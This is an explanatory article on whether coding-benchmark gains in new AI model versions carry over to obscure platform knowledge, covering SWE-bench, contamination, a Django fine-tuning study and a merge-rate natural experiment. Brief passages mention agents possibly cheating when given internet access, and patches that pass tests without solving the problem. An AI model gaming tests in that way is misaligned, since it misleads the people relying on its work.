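# Do coding-benchmark gains in new AI model versions carry over to tasks that need obscure platform knowledge?

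## What do coding tests measure, and what counts as obscure platform knowledge?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text, and many of them can write computer programs. Developers release new versions every few months, usually with higher scores on coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded programming tasks. Programmers often want to know whether a new version can handle an old database, an unusual language or their employer's in-house software. This work depends on platform knowledge, meaning facts about how a particular language, library, operating system or service behaves that a programmer cannot work out from general skill. A version with a higher benchmark score may or may not have more of this knowledge.

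### Versions, harnesses and agents

A model version is one named release of a model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* (2026), a study by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, describes two stages in building a model. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge mix of web text, documentation and code. In post-training, the developer uses much smaller sets of material to adjust the model for uses such as chat or coding assistance. A developer can redo only the post-training and release the result under a new number, so a buyer can't assume that a new version has learned new facts.

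On its own, a model can only take in and produce text. The software that lets it open files and run programs is called a harness. In Junie, the tool discussed in JetBrains' *Agentic AI Coding Research* (2026), the model can inspect and edit files, search for names in the code, run commands and execute tests. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output as text, and the model uses that output to choose its next step. A model that works in this loop over many steps is called a coding agent.

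### How a benchmark grades an answer

The simplest benchmarks use self-contained problems. For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 of them from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. In the main part of the test, the model writes a program based on a problem description and a few example inputs and outputs. The program must then pass every test case in a set the model has not seen, with an average of about 17 per problem. The score, called pass@1, is the percentage of problems solved in a single try.

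Contest problems of this kind require reasoning and an ordinary command of a programming language but very little platform knowledge, because the problem statement supplies nearly everything else.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is much closer to a programmer's daily work. Its tasks come from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. A change was kept only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue, it edited the project's test files, and at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks. The average issue report is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, while the human fix edits about 33 lines, so much of the difficulty is in finding which code to change.

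One task, from the web framework Django, appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Django's username check accepted names that ended in an invisible line break. The grading goes like this:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and Django's code as it stood before the repair. It does not see the tests.
2. The model submits a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. The human fix replaced `$` with `\Z` in two patterns. In Python, `$` matches at the end of a text but also just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only at the very end.
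3. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests that failed on the old code. These must now pass.
4. The grader also runs regression tests, which passed before the repair and must still pass, to catch a patch that breaks something else.

The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks in which every test passes. With one attempt per task, that is again pass@1.

In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It had no agent tools, so a search program picked files from the repository and pasted them into the model's input. Most later scores come from agents and use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI and a group of software engineers screened in 2024. The *SWE-bench Verified* results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of September 2026. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new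 models because scores are already so close to the maximum.

The same page shows how much a score depends on the harness. GPT 5.5 resolved 82.6% of the tasks in a bare harness whose only tool is the command line, 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% in a third harness, Factory. That gap of about six points is close to the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 (82.0%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (88.6%) in the bare harness. Someone who changes the model version and the harness at the same time therefore cannot tell which change improved the results.

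Test results are also an imperfect measure of whether a model has done the job. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks from the Verified set that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Tests can also pass code that is not good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing patches from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, though the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

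### Contamination, and what the model may consult

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or their solutions appear in a model's training data. SWE-bench is highly prone to contamination because its tasks come from public projects whose code many AI developers use for training. When OpenAI tested for contamination, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the username fix, including `\Z`, given only the task's ID number.

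LiveCodeBench records the release date of each contest problem, so a tester can count only those that appeared after a model's training data ended. Jain and colleagues found that one DeepSeek model's scores fell sharply on LeetCode problems released after August 2023, and that GPT-4o's scores fell on problems from around its own cutoff date.

Contamination and platform knowledge can be hard to tell apart. In another Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and it supplied the parameter. That recall spoils the test result, but the same knowledge would help a programmer who works with Django 4.1. So a SWE-bench score can rise because a model remembers more about a platform. That platform may not be obscure, though. By JetBrains'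 count, Django alone makes up almost half of SWE-bench Verified, and it is one of the best-known web frameworks.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI had withdrawn that recommendation by July, after an audit in which it judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks to be broken.

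Tests also differ in what the model may consult. In a closed-book test, such as the code-writing part of LiveCodeBench, the model cannot read documentation, search or run code. In an open-book test it may do some or all of these. SWE-bench is a restricted open-book test. The agent can run commands and read all of the project's source, but the tester may cut off its internet access. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* does this to prevent cheating. The restriction matters little for a task on Django when all of Django is on the disk, but it would matter far more for a task that depends on a remote service whose manual is on the web.

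### Five kinds of platform knowledge

SWE-bench covers one programming language and a dozen well-known projects, and Epoch AI describes its Verified subset as mainly a test of simple bug fixes. The benchmark leaves out a great deal of platform knowledge, which comes in five kinds.

- Rare languages, for which little public code exists. The array language J is one; a programmer fluent in Python can read a line of J and not recognise a single operation.
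- Niche public libraries. Here the language may be common and only the library rare, for example a Python package that controls one make of laboratory instrument. General skill covers the syntax. It does not cover the names of the functions, the order of their arguments or the units they expect.
- Interfaces changed after training. An application programming interface, or API, is the set of functions and rules by which a program uses a library or service, and its owners revise it. A model whose training data ended before Django 4.1 cannot recall `edit_only`.
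- Private frameworks, which a company writes for itself and does not publish. Microsoft (2026), listing what SWE-bench leaves out, begins with the customer's own proprietary development kit, which the model has never seen.
- Edge-case behaviour that the documentation covers badly or not at all. The platform itself may be famous. Only the corner is obscure.

These kinds of knowledge are worth separating because the missing facts are in different places. Facts about a rare language or a niche library are public but scarce, so a model may have seen some of them in training, and a manual usually exists for the rest. A changed interface also has a manual, but the model has learned an older answer that looks correct, so it may not check the manual. Facts about a private framework exist only in the company's own files and its employees' memories, so training on public text can't supply them. Undocumented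 behaviour may not be described anywhere, and the only way to learn it is to run the code. Real jobs often involve several of these kinds at once, as when a company has built its private framework on a niche library that has since changed.

### A worked example: the empty string in Oracle

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. It has a special marker, null, for a value that is absent. It also has the empty string, written `''`, which is a piece of text with no characters in it. MySQL's *Problems with NULL Values*, from the manual of a widely used database, illustrates the difference with a column of phone numbers: null can stand for a number that nobody knows, and the empty string for a person who has no phone. To find the people without a phone, a MySQL programmer writes:

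```sql
SELECT * FROM my_table WHERE phone = '';
```

This is correct in MySQL. In Oracle Database, another common system, the same line runs without an error but returns nothing, even if the programmer has entered people without phones.

Two rules in Oracle's *Nulls* explain this result. Oracle Database treats a character value of length zero as null, and any comparison with null using `=` evaluates to UNKNOWN. A `WHERE` clause drops every row for which its condition is UNKNOWN, so `phone = ''` compares the phone number with null and never matches a row. Only `IS NULL` and `IS NOT NULL` can test for null.

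Suppose the table holds three people. Ann has a phone number. Ben's number is unknown, so the program stores null. Cem has no phone, so the program stores `''`.

| Condition | MySQL returns | Oracle returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `phone = ''` | Cem | nobody |
| `phone IS NULL` | Ben | Ben and Cem |
| `phone <> ''` (not equal) | Ann | nobody |

The last row is the worst case because it is a natural way to list everyone the company can call, and in Oracle it leaves out Ann as well.

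The *Nulls* page, written for the older release 12.2, warns that Oracle's treatment of empty strings as NULL may change, but it has not changed so far. Oracle's *JSON*, a guide to newer features, says that the company's SQL still cannot tell the two values apart and that this "can sometimes confuse users". Modern SQL's *NULL*, which compares the major databases, records the same behaviour in Oracle 23.26.0.

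This quirk is well documented, and most experienced Oracle programmers know it, but it has a much more obscure exception. In *Empty string is not the same as null*, a post on Oracle's user forum, Scheffer (2020) used PL/SQL, the language for programs that run inside the database, to build a small `json_object_t`, an object that holds data in JSON, a common text format for exchanging data. Scheffer set a variable to null and added it to the object, then set the same variable to `''` and added it again. The first came out as `null` and the second as an empty string, so on release 12.2 the database did distinguish between them in this case. Scheffer had found only the documentation page that states the opposite, and asked whether any documentation mentioned the exception.

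### Recalling, finding out and applying

A coding agent may need three separate abilities to move the phone-number application from MySQL to Oracle correctly.

When a task calls for it, the agent may recall from the model's training that Oracle treats the empty string as null. A closed-book question tests this recall directly.

It may find the fact out, by reading the manual or by experiment. The experiment is tiny. A self-described Oracle newbie, posting under the user number 551707 (2006), in *Treatment of zero-length strings as NULLs?*, ran essentially this:

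```sql
SELECT CASE WHEN '' IS NULL THEN 'null' ELSE 'not null' END FROM dual;
```

Oracle returned `null`, whereas the equivalent check in MySQL's manual returns 0, meaning false. An agent with a live Oracle database could test this in seconds, but it would have little reason to, because the faulty query raises no error and gives the same result in both systems on an empty test table. How the agent checks also matters, because for Scheffer's JSON object it would get the right answer by running the code but the wrong one by reading the *Nulls* page.

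Then the agent has to apply the fact. A model can state the rule correctly when asked and still write `phone = ''` in the fortieth file of a long migration. Or it can make the obvious repair, `phone IS NULL`, which returns rows but includes Ben along with Cem. A correct version needs another way to record that a person has no phone, perhaps a separate column, and changes to the code that stores and reads the data. The manual's sentence about zero-length strings doesn't cover any of this, so the agent also needs general programming skill, though that skill could not have supplied the fact itself.

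A pass-or-fail grade does not distinguish between recall, finding out and application. If an old version botches the migration and a new one gets it right, the new model may have remembered the rule, run the one-line check, or taken more care with a fact both versions already knew. These explanations lead to different expectations about the next task. Better memory of Oracle does not help with a private framework that was never in the training data. A stronger habit of checking could help there a good deal if the agent has something to run or read, and more careful application helps wherever somebody supplies the facts. Benchmark scores do not show which of these improved, and JetBrains' study gives some reason for caution, since models tuned for SWE-bench often did no better on other tasks from Django's own code. A programmer with an obscure platform needs to know separately whether a new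 version improves recall, finding out and application.

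## Do higher scores carry over to other tests and to everyday work?

Models rarely improve on one benchmark alone, which is the best reason to expect a higher score to carry over. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks, including tests of programming, science and competition mathematics, into a single index. A model's place on that index predicts its scores on the separate benchmarks well. If whatever raises a model's index score also helps it work with an old database or an in-house library, a programmer could simply pick the version with the higher score.

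### One factor behind many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first sum accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even: 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond, 0.29 for the programming test Aider polyglot, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same method to 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and also found that scores on different benchmarks rise together.

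Rank correlation, a simpler measure, gives a similar result. Epoch AI puts the median correlation between pairs of benchmarks at 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically. Pairs from different fields correlate nearly as strongly as pairs from the same field.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart. Some of the data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Epoch AI warns that rankings may differ more between benchmarks when models are released close together, which matters to someone choosing between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

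Epoch AI offers two explanations for why the scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all these tasks, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything, presumably including work on obscure platforms. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers invest in improving each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

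The second component in the analysis is slight evidence for the contingent world, though it is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and mathematics benefited less.

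The difference matters a lot for rare platforms, because few customers ask a developer to improve a model's command of the programming language J or of one laboratory instrument. As a test, Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual follow the common factor.

### Longer tasks with checkable answers

METR's recent results strengthen the case for carry-over because they include new, harder tasks. On METR's original chart of "time horizons", the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart for public models and added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time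 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A time horizon is a task length measured in human working time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR first times skilled people attempting the tasks. For each model, it then fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

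The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

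The gains are real and fast, but how long a task takes a person doesn't reliably show whether it needs obscure knowledge. One task may take 20 hours because it involves a lot of ordinary programming, and another because the manual is wrong and somebody has to discover what the platform actually does. A longer time horizon could come entirely from improvement on the first kind of task.

The gains are also largest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have explicitly targeted and where automatic checking makes trial-and-error training practical. Results were weaker on some tasks METR added that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful.

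### Models tuned for SWE-bench: the Django study

The evidence above concerns broad trends. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested carry-over much more directly in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, the paper behind JetBrains' article on the "meaning gap". They chose Django because it makes up a large share of SWE-bench Verified. If training for SWE-bench improves a model's general ability to work on a codebase, the model should also do better on other tasks from Django's code.

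They built three tasks from version 4.0.4. Each concerns a method, which is a function that belongs to a class of objects.

- In method generation, the model receives a source file with one method's body removed, plus a description of what the method does, and writes the body.
- In method completion, it receives the file up to the middle of a method, with no added description, and writes the rest.
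- In program repair, one method in the file is broken. The model also receives the error output from Django's tests and has to find and correct the method.

The test set has 359 methods. Shibaev and colleagues chose the tests for grading each method by replacing its body with a line that returns nothing and noting which of Django's tests failed. If none failed, they dropped the method. Models had one attempt at each item and no tools. As a further check, they used 341 recent LiveCodeBench problems, which are unrelated to Django.

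They then compared seven checkpoints (saved copies of a model at some stage of training) with the original models. Other groups had made these checkpoints by further training openly available Qwen models on records of agents resolving SWE-bench-style issues. The table gives the change in percentage points after that extra training.

| Checkpoint | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
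| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | -11.4 | -33.4 | -2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | -2.5 | -5.6 | -0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | -5.0 | -7.2 | -2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | -2.0 | -6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | -9.8 | -2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | -47.1 | -48.8 | -16.2 | -8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | -0.9 |

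All seven checkpoints gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, but in 28 comparisons on other tests, scores fell 18 times and rose 10 times. Six of the checkpoints improved on method generation, each by less than five points. A score of about 65% on that test's 359 items has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, so most of those six gains are hard to distinguish from chance.

Some of the falls in score overstate the loss of coding ability. SWE-agent-LM-7B's score collapsed largely because the model wrapped its answers in the format of an agent's commands, which the grader could not read. Across all checkpoints, format and parsing problems accounted for 47.2% of the cases in which a previously correct answer became wrong, and errors in the code accounted for the other 52.8%.

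A smaller experiment suggests that the extra training made the model far better at working through an agent harness but hardly any better at writing Django methods. When Shibaev and colleagues ran SWE-agent-LM-32B in a harness with a limit of ten steps, it solved 39.6% of the method-generation items, compared with 8.6% for the untuned model in the same harness. Without a harness, the tuned model scored 66.6% and the untuned model 64.1%. Skill with a harness can be valuable, since most people now use coding agents, but it is different from knowing more about Django.

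The researchers also trained two Qwen models on one Django task at a time, with 3,180 examples. In all six cases, the model improved on the task it was trained on, by between 5 and 23 points. On the other tasks, including LiveCodeBench, scores rose in five cases and fell in 13.

### From tuned open models to frontier releases

These results show that a model can gain 30 points on SWE-bench Verified and almost nothing on neighbouring tasks. The same may not happen when Anthropic or OpenAI releases a new version. The checkpoints were small models with narrow extra training, whereas a major release may involve fresh pre-training and much broader post-training.

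Shibaev and colleagues ran several commercial models on the same Django tasks, mainly to confirm that the tasks were solvable, and the newer models mostly did better. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by 8 points on generation, 13 on completion and 18 on repair. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 27 points on completion and 3 on generation, but scored 7 points lower on repair. The paper accepts that benchmarks capture large differences between models, but argues that benchmarks become unreliable when models are close.

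The study gives anyone choosing between two frontier versions a reason to ask what changed between them. A higher score after narrow post-training deserves more suspicion than one that comes with gains across many unrelated tests. Even the successes were in one of the best-known Python codebases, so rare platforms remain untested.

### How a harder test changes the picture

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified because of contamination and faulty tests. These problems also make a rising score weaker evidence of improvement, because a version that has memorized more of the solutions can score higher without being better at an unseen task. In a separate post on faulty benchmarks, OpenAI says some tests are too strict because programmers wrote them to check one specific change, often after long discussions with colleagues, and never meant them to judge every possible solution.

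Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build a test closer to a maintainer's standards. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task, using projects they maintain. They grade each solution against weighted criteria, and a solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Some criteria cover requirements that aren't in the prompt but that a careful programmer would infer, such as fixing the same bug in related code.

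The model solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those for version 1.1. Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 (place) | Version 2.0 (place) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% (1st) | 45.5% (1st) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% (2nd) | 42.8% (2nd) |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% (3rd) | 23.9% (6th) |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% (4th) | 28.6% (3rd) |
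| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% (5th) | 26.3% (4th) |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% (6th) | 24.3% (5th) |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% (7th) | 17.7% (8th) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% (8th) | 19.3% (7th) |

The eight models rank in mostly the same order on versions 1.1 and 2.0, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The top two keep their places, but SWE-2 falls from third to sixth. The gaps between scores change much more than the order. All eight models score within 11 points of each other on version 1.1, but their scores spread over 28 points on version 2.0. Grok 4.7 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 7 points on the older version and by 17 on the newer one.

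The stricter zero-score rule probably accounts for some of that spread, because missing one requirement can give an otherwise good solution a zero. But programming work with many unstated requirements, such as handling undocumented platform behaviour, can fail in a similar way. Two models that look close on an easier test may therefore be far apart on such work.

Models with nearly equal scores can also fail in different ways. In *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles*, Plantenberg and Damonte ran Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in JetBrains' Junie agent on 523 tasks. Opus resolved 51.1% and Gemini 48.6%, and the two had the same outcome on 430 tasks. Language models then judged the agents' logs and patches, and found moderate or severe hallucination in 37.3% of Gemini's runs and about 25% of Opus's (130 runs). Hallucination included relying on interfaces and dependencies that the agent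 had not verified.

However, Opus ran no executable check in 123 runs, while Gemini was more likely to run the code and use the result. AI graders made these judgments with only one reference solution for comparison, so the percentages are approximate. Still, inventing an interface and failing to check one are habits that would hurt performance on a little-known library, and neither can be inferred from a 2.5-point gap in the overall score.

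### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Testers choose the tasks in benchmarks, but a US export-control directive in June 2026 made it possible to look at work that programmers had chosen for themselves. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. The directive forced the company to withdraw it on June 12, and access returned on July 1. For those 19 days, everyone who had started using Fable 5 had to use something else, mostly Claude Opus 4.8.

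Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, treated this as a natural experiment. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, 10.8 points higher than Opus 4.8 at 69.2%. With 731 public tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that lead is about 6.4 to 15.2 points if the two results are independent. The lead is therefore larger than chance would explain, though OpenAI's later audit of faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro leaves some doubt about what the benchmark measures.

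Hua tracked whether pull requests on GitHub were merged, meaning added to the project's code. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can add a line naming the model it used, which let Hua identify 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and had no line naming Fable 5. The study divides the period into four phases.

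| Phase | Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Its share of the 297 developers' pull requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P0 | May 26 to June 9 | not yet released | none |
| P1 | June 9 to 12 | available | 82.3% |
| P2 | June 15 to 30 | suspended | 0.9% |
| P3 | July 2 to 15 | restored | 26.9% |

Hua used difference-in-differences to separate the effect of losing Fable 5 from everything else that happened in late June. Suppose the share of pull requests merged within a week had fallen from 94% to 91% among Fable 5 users when the model became unavailable, and from 92% to 91% in a comparison group over the same days. The comparison group's one-point fall would be attributed to whatever affected both groups, and the remaining two points would be the estimated effect of losing Fable 5.

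The full version does this for every developer and every day at once:

$$Y_{it} = \beta_1 P1_{it} + \beta_3 P3_{it} + \beta_0 P0_{it} + \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$Y_{it}$ is 1 if the pull request that developer $i$ opened on day $t$ was merged within seven days, and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs lasting differences between developers, such as a habit of merging everything, and $\gamma_t$ absorbs effects common to all developers on a given day. $P0$, $P1$ and $P3$ each equal 1 only for pull requests from Fable 5 users in that phase. $P2$, the suspension, is the baseline, so it has no term. $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error term.

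Each $\beta$ is the difference between that phase and the suspension, after allowing for the comparison group. The effect of having Fable 5 is the average of the $\beta$s for the two phases in which people could use it, $(\beta_1 + \beta_3)/2$. The method assumes that, without the suspension, the two groups' merge rates would have moved in parallel. $\beta_0$ is a partial check on this assumption, because nobody had Fable 5 in P0 or P2, so it should be close to zero. The estimate is -2.6 points, with an interval from -6.2 to +1.1, so there is no clear sign of a problem.

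Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval -1.4 to +4.3), which is compatible with no effect, a small loss or a gain of up to about four points. Developers with access used the model for only some of their work, so Hua also estimated the effect per pull request that used it, which was +2.7 points (interval -2.6 to +8.0).

Hua then looked at ordinary upgrades from April to September 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 and Opus 4.8 to 5, and compared 1,208 developers' pull requests in the week before and the week after they switched. Pooled over five upgrades, the merge rate changed by -0.9 points (-1.9 to +0.2), although the new versions had scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who did not, but this difference could easily be chance (-4.9% to +10.2%).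 The share of pull requests that failed an automated check also barely changed.

The upgrade results are weaker evidence of cause and effect, because these developers chose when to switch and a fault in Claude Code affected one of the weeks. Hua points out that developers who are eager to switch are probably good at using new tools, which would make an upgrade look better than it was.

### Could a real improvement have stayed hidden?

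A real improvement could go undetected, most likely because the outcome measured is whether a pull request gets merged. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, 95% of those merged were merged by their own authors, and 90% of the sample had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. A merge in this data mostly means that a developer looked at the agent's work, perhaps briefly, and decided to keep it. If a new version writes better code where the user would have accepted the older version's code anyway, the merge rate stays the same.

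The merge rate also had little room to improve. Before the upgrades, developers merged about 95% of their pull requests within a week, and most had merged all of theirs. During the suspension, the rate for Fable 5 users was about 92% across all their pull requests. From there, a gain of 4.3 points, the top of Hua's interval, would have eliminated about half of the remaining failures, which most people would call a large improvement.

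Hua looked at outcomes with more room to improve. Developers had merged about three quarters of their pull requests within an hour, and access to Fable 5 changed that share by 0.0 points. Among developers who had at least one unmerged pull request before an upgrade, the merge rate of those who switched fell by 1.3 points relative to those who did not. Neither result suggests a gain, but the intervals are about plus or minus six points, so they don't rule out a moderate one.

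Another possibility is that people do not give agents the tasks on which versions differ. Hua cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, who mostly delegated work that was low-stakes and easy to check. Judging by their pull request descriptions, developers also did not move on to harder tasks after an upgrade. If the older version can already do nearly everything people ask of it, this kind of data will show little improvement from a better one. If developers keep tasks such as an awkward Oracle migration for humans, the data also cannot show whether the new version could have done them.

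Hua recorded who owned the project, how long the description was and whether the change was a new feature, but did not separate pull requests by language or library, so the study has no separate result for niche platforms. Even a large improvement on those platforms might not be visible in the average. If 2% of pull requests depended on obscure platform knowledge and a new version raised their merge rate from 60% to 90%, the overall rate would rise by 0.6 points, well inside the interval for Fable 5.

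The experiment rules out a large, general rise in the share of agent work that developers keep. It doesn't show whether the new versions saved time, wrote better code or solved a few hard problems that the old ones could not. Its sample is also unusual, because only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description.

### Why passing tests and doing the job come apart

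Work is held to much higher standards when someone other than its author reviews it. For its March 2026 note on test-passing patches, METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one, and they approved only 68% of the human patches. METR used that figure as the baseline, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

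After that adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still about 24 points below the automated test score. Some rejections were over style or project conventions. In more serious cases, the patch broke other code or passed every test without solving the problem. These cases are the greater worry on an obscure platform, because the test writer may not know about its odd behaviour either.

A benchmark can overstate or understate the improvement from one model version to the next. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, many more patches passed the tests, but maintainers also found core functional faults in more of the passing patches. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests do not measure.

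METR also estimated that approval by maintainers was improving about 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. It treats this as weak evidence because the result depends on which models are in the sample. The newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is several generations behind the current models. All three projects are popular Python tools.

Benchmarks also have a different mix of tasks from daily work. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, analysed about 14,000 messages from 4,782 sessions in which programmers used a coding agent inside JetBrains' editors. A language model sorted each message into one of 16 types. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro but under half of what these programmers asked for. The rest included requests to plan a change, review code, run something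 or explain existing code. The sorting is approximate, since three models agreed on only about 76% of the labels.

The requests were also short. The first message in a session averaged 31 words, compared with 195 for an issue report in the original SWE-bench. Users often gave their requirements gradually, and a third of the sessions had at least three messages from the user.

Slinko and colleagues tested whether real work is harder for agents because information arrives a little at a time. They split each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three successive messages without removing any requirement, then ran four models on both forms. Splitting the tasks roughly doubled the cost but did not consistently change the share solved. The order in which information arrives therefore seems to matter less for success than whether it arrives at all. The experiment did not test the effect of missing information,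 and a real user's 31 words may leave out the one fact about the platform on which the task depends.

The study does not record which platforms people were working on. Its nearest category is general questions about programming, frameworks, libraries and tools, which made up 9.7% of messages in the longer sessions. Someone who asks how an unfamiliar library handles empty values gets a written explanation that no test suite checks. If the explanation is wrong, the mistake shows up later in code the programmer based on it.

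## How does a new version come to know more about a rare platform?

When a model answers a question about an unfamiliar library from memory, it relies on what it learned in training. In pre-training, it repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. Each appearance of a function's name shifts the parameters a little, and a name that appears only a few times may not shift them enough for the model to reproduce it later. How much a new version knows about a rare platform therefore depends on how much text about the platform its developer trained it on, how recent that text is, and how large the model is.

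### Rare facts and large models

The best-known early study of how models learn rare facts is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal and colleagues (2023). For each trivia question in their tests, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. To check that the documents caused the difference, the researchers deleted some of them and retrained a smaller model from scratch, and its accuracy on the affected questions fell.

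Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude before size alone made them good at the rarest ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured the effect of repetition more precisely in their *Physics of Language Models* series. They trained models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how often each fact appeared. The models stored about two bits of information per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, but only about one bit when they saw it 100 times. So a rare fact needs more of a model's capacity than a common one, and extra parameters help most with facts a smaller model could not hold.

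The same should be true of platform knowledge. The fact that Oracle treats the empty string as null has appeared in manuals, tutorials and forum answers for decades, while the exception Scheffer found for JSON objects may appear in only a few places.

A model that has seen a fact only once may still give an answer, which could be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) estimates this risk for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training is expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Function names are easier to predict than birthdays because programmers follow conventions, but those conventions mislead the model when a library is unusual.

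### Cutoff dates

A model's training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, so the model has no memory of anything published later. Facts from shortly before the cutoff are also harder for it to learn, because few people had written about them by then. If a library renamed a function two months before the cutoff, the training text may contain ten years of examples with the old name and very few with the new one, and the model will probably write the old one.

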